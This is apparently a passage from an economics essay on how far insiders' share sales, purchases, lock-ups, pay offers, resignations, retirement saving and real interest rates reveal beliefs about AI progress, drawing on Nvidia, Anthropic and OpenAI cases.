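The unwanted risk costs her c × a²/2, where a is the share she keeps and c is larger if the project is riskier or she dislikes risk more.

If c is 100, an owner who keeps 25% of the project convinces investors that it is worth 3.8 more than it costs, and one who keeps 50% convinces them that it is worth 19.3 more. Suppose the true figure is 3.8. If she keeps 25%, she comes out 0.6 ahead after allowing for risk. If she keeps 50% to fool investors, she gets a better price for the half she sells, but the extra risk leaves her about 1 behind. An owner whose project really is worth 19.3 more than it costs does best by keeping 50%.

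Jensen Huang looks like the owner in this model. The Daily Jagran's *Jensen Huang Set To Lose Rs 900 Crore Following His Nvidia Exit* puts Nvidia shares at nearly 97% of his wealth. He held about 812 million of them, worth $135 billion, when he resigned in November 2026. (His resignation followed a scandal about his private life, as Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) describes, so it is not evidence about AI.)

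But Huang had also sold about $3 billion of shares since 1999, enough to live very well even if the rest became worthless. In the model's terms, his c may be small, in which case keeping the shares was a small sacrifice. He also had a tax reason to keep them, since a sale would trigger a large bill that his heirs could mostly avoid if he held the shares until he died. Realtid's *Jensen Huang kan sälja aktier för miljarder* adds that his stake equals about six days of trading in Nvidia shares, so selling quickly could push down the price.

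Company filings can also make a transfer look like a sale. In March 2026, Huang and his wife moved 59 million shares worth $10.7 billion into a family trust. Business Standard's *Huang, wife transfer 59 mn Nvidia shares worth $10.7 bn* reports that the move completed a 2016 estate plan and that they sold none of the shares.

### Why selling is weak evidence

An optimist can have good reason to sell most of her shares. Suppose an employee's whole wealth is in shares that have a 50% chance of tripling and a 50% chance of becoming worthless. Their expected gain is 50%. If every doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, her best choice is still to sell three-quarters of them.

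Executives also schedule many of their sales months ahead, using plans under the US securities rule 10b5-1. They must adopt a plan when they have no important undisclosed information, and since 2023 officers and directors have had to wait at least 90 days before the first sale. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Will Make Nearly $1 Billion This Year* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Huang adopted a plan on March 20, 2025, to sell up to six million shares by the end of the year. That was about 0.7% of his holding, and he made his first sale in June. According to Quartz's *Jensen Huang starts selling Nvidia stock*, analysts saw this as financial planning. Nvidia had reached a record valuation after a similar plan in 2024 and early 2025, so an outsider who took the earlier plan as a warning would have been wrong.

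The law also complicates the usual interpretation of insider sales. El Cronista's *¿Jensen Huang venderá sus u$s 135.000 millones en acciones de Nvidia?* quotes Jesse Fried, a corporate governance expert at Harvard, who says Huang can't sell while he knows of undisclosed bad news that could lower the share price. But he can sell while he knows of undisclosed good news, because he doesn't profit from that news by selling. If insiders obey the law, an unplanned sale suggests they don't know of any important undisclosed bad news.

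Nvidia director Mark Stevens sold about $947 million of shares between August 31 and September 18, 2026, without a prearranged plan. He kept 27.5 million shares, about 87% of his holding, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Board Member Cashed Out Nearly $1B Just Before Huang Scandal*, which notes that no one has established any illegal trading. An unplanned sale is usually more informative than a planned one because the seller chooses the moment. But Nvidia's shares later fell amid the scandal around Huang, so the timing doesn't show what Stevens thought about AI. He had sold more than 600,000 shares in June 2025 at about $145 each, and by September 2026 the price had risen by more than half.

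Taxes may explain some large share sales by insiders at the hyperscalers. Satya Nadella sold about half of his Microsoft shares in November 2021, weeks before Washington State introduced a capital gains tax. Jeff Bezos sold about $8.5 billion of Amazon shares in February 2024, a few months after he announced his move from Washington to Florida, which has no such tax. Both companies then greatly increased their spending on AI.

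### What insiders' trades predict

Research on share prices supports this caution about sales. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee, in *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001), studied insider trades at all companies on the main American exchanges from 1975 to 1995. Purchases helped predict returns, mostly at smaller companies, but sales did not. Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser (2003) found that insiders' purchases beat comparable investments by more than 6% a year, while the shares they sold did not do significantly better or worse.

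Some sales are more informative than average. In *Decoding Inside Information* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski separated insiders who traded in the same month every year from those who traded irregularly. The regular trades did not predict returns, but a portfolio that bought what the irregular traders bought and bet against what they sold earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month. Alan Jagolinzer (2009) found that even sales under prearranged plans tended to come before bad company news, though his data predate the 90-day wait.

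Purchases would therefore be better evidence, but executives at AI companies are paid so much in stock that they seldom buy more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offered two possible examples. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a fund set up by Reed Hastings, a director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Another director, Christopher Liddell, and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million through a trust. Hastings's fund is a donor-advised fund, which holds money already given to charity, so the Liddells' much smaller purchase might cost them more than Hastings's would cost him. Neither expression of interest shows that a purchase took place.

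### Employees and founders at the labs

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized more than $10 billion of sales, and CNBC reported that people inside the company saw the shortfall as a sign of confidence in it. Confidence may explain the shortfall, but some employees had been able to sell in earlier rounds, and others may have been waiting for a stock market listing.

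Anthropic's employees have also been able to sell shares. In 2025, the company let people who had been there at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The rules therefore required them to keep at least 80%, whatever they believed. In April 2026, shareholders including employees sold about 180 million shares at $25.91, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports. Anthropic listed at $83 seven months later, so the employees who sold received less than a third of the listing price. They probably sold more because they wanted a house or some financial security than because they doubted Anthropic.

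Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holdings. Each founder's shares come to almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the original price range given in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders probably agreed on that round sum together, so the sales probably don't reflect seven separate judgments about the share price. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold nothing, although nearly all of his 9.5 million shares are options.

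The founders kept more than 98% of their shares, and they don't seem to need them for control, because a separate share carries 50.1% of the votes. But they have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, each founder still had about $23 billion of shares. If the price halved, a founder would lose about $11.5 billion on paper, but $9.2 billion of that would have gone to charity. The founders are therefore risking much less of their own money by staying undiversified than their holdings suggest, though they may care a great deal about what the charities receive.

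A lock-up also keeps the founders from selling much more for now. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they must generally wait up to 365 days after the prospectus date, but can transfer up to 29% of their shares from about May 2027. Other staff and directors could start selling on the first trading day, when up to 316 million shares became eligible.

Agreeing to a long lock-up could signal confidence, since an owner who expected bad news would want to sell early. But Alon Brav and Paul Gompers (2003) studied 2,794 listings and concluded that lock-ups mainly reassure new shareholders that insiders won't take advantage of them. Whether the founders sell after May 2027 will be better evidence of their beliefs than the fact that they held shares they couldn't sell.

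### The price of researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers unusually high pay. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, who was 24, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. Meta doubled its offer because Deitke wanted more and other employers were competing for the same small group of people, not because it had become twice as optimistic about AI.

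The larger offer came to about $62.5 million a year, or less than 0.1% of Meta's 2025 capex. If Deitke could make Meta's computing equipment 0.1% more productive, he would be worth his pay. A company that has already decided to spend $72 billion on equipment therefore has good reason to make such offers, and an outsider who already knows the capex learns little more from them.

Researchers' career decisions are more personal evidence, but they are hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Turning it down could have shown great faith in his start-up, but he joined Meta a few months later.

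Moves between labs mostly show which lab people prefer. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Both labs train very large models, so the ratio isn't evidence of whether engineers believe in scaling.

Moves to companies with different methods are more relevant. Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to develop "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver left Google DeepMind for a start-up built around reinforcement learning. Both men knew a lot about frontier research and gave up senior jobs. But LeCun had argued for years that language models were a dead end, so his departure didn't reveal a new belief. Prominent researchers also risk little by leaving, because they can raise money easily and return to a large lab if they fail. And a start-up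 that can't outspend Google has to offer investors something other than scale, as Ilya Sutskever's did.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before he would have received his first shares (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in AI because he owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

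Jacob Coxon resigned because of the danger he saw in AI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his resignation post, in which he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

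Coxon's resignation over the risk of extinction is indirect evidence that he expected much more powerful AI, since someone who thought AI had reached a plateau would be unlikely to resign for that reason. His post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, also claimed that progress was not slowing. He was well placed to know, because he had spent three years researching pre-training, the subject of the plateau reports. But he could have expected progress from any method, not only pre-training, and a person who thinks AI will probably disappoint may still resign over a 10% chance of catastrophe.

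Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later led the AI 2027 project, took a larger personal risk. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares he had already earned, which he estimated were about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

Such cases are rare, and Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. The people who stayed may have been as worried as Coxon, who says many at Anthropic understand the risks but think someone less responsible would build the technology if they didn't.

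### Saving less for retirement

Some people who expect AI to transform or end the world aren't saving for retirement. The Atlantic reported in August 2025 that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, wasn't putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, said something similar, though he also thought everything might be automated by the time he would retire. Neither works at a company building AI data centers.

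The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and it is unclear whether insiders' beliefs about AI would lead them to save more or less. Someone who expects extinction or universal abundance has less reason to save, while someone who expects AI to make labor nearly worthless should save more, because income would go to people who own capital. An AI researcher with $10 million in shares may ignore a retirement account because he doesn't need it.

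### A check from interest rates

If many people expected transformative AI soon, their saving and borrowing should affect interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of an essay they published in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow more. People who expect to die also save less. Either way, lenders become scarcer and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. A simple version of the theory is:

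real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues compared inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts across countries, and found that real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. They also cite research from the Cold War that found people who feared nuclear war saved less.

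The size of the effect depends heavily on how sure people are. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then either continues at 2% or jumps to 20% for the next twenty. The same assumptions give these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of the jump | Real 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would also add about 0.7 percentage points to interest rates. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that investors are nearly certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence against the idea that they give it a modest chance.

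At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.9% over ten years and 2.6% over 30. The 30-year rate had risen by about one point since January 2023. If AI were the only cause, that rise would be consistent with roughly a one-in-four chance of the jump in this example. But government borrowing and central bank policy also affect rates. So does heavy borrowing to build data centers, even if the borrowers expect only more cloud customers.

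The main reply to Chow and colleagues is that bond investors may not have thought much about AI. Those who have could bet on higher rates, but they may not have enough money to move a market worth trillions of dollars, and they couldn't collect their winnings if humanity went extinct. Rates might also fall if AI's profits go mainly to wealthy people who save them, as in Caballero's model. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields mostly fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple theory, this means investors had become less confident of very fast growth or less afraid of disaster. Lab insiders own too few bonds to set the price, so yields are evidence of what the wider market believes.

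The table gives a rough rating of each act as evidence of what the people involved believe about AI progress.

| Act | Private information | Personal cost | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder keeps a large stake | High | Moderate, lower after large sales or charity pledges | Tax, control, lock-up |
| Executive sells under a plan | High, but the law limits its use | Low | Diversification, tax |
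| Insider buys with own money | High | High | Control, reassuring investors |
| Employee sells in a company buyback | Moderate | Low | Diversification, buying a house |
| Company makes a huge pay offer | Moderate | Low for hired managers | Competition for staff, capex already planned |
| Researcher leaves to try another method | High | Moderate | Independence, too little money to scale |
| Researcher resigns before shares vest | High | Moderate to high | Fear of AI, conscience |
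| Person saves less for retirement | Usually low | Low for the wealthy | Existing wealth, fear of extinction |
| Investors accept low long-term rates | Low | High if wrong | Inattention, central bank policy |
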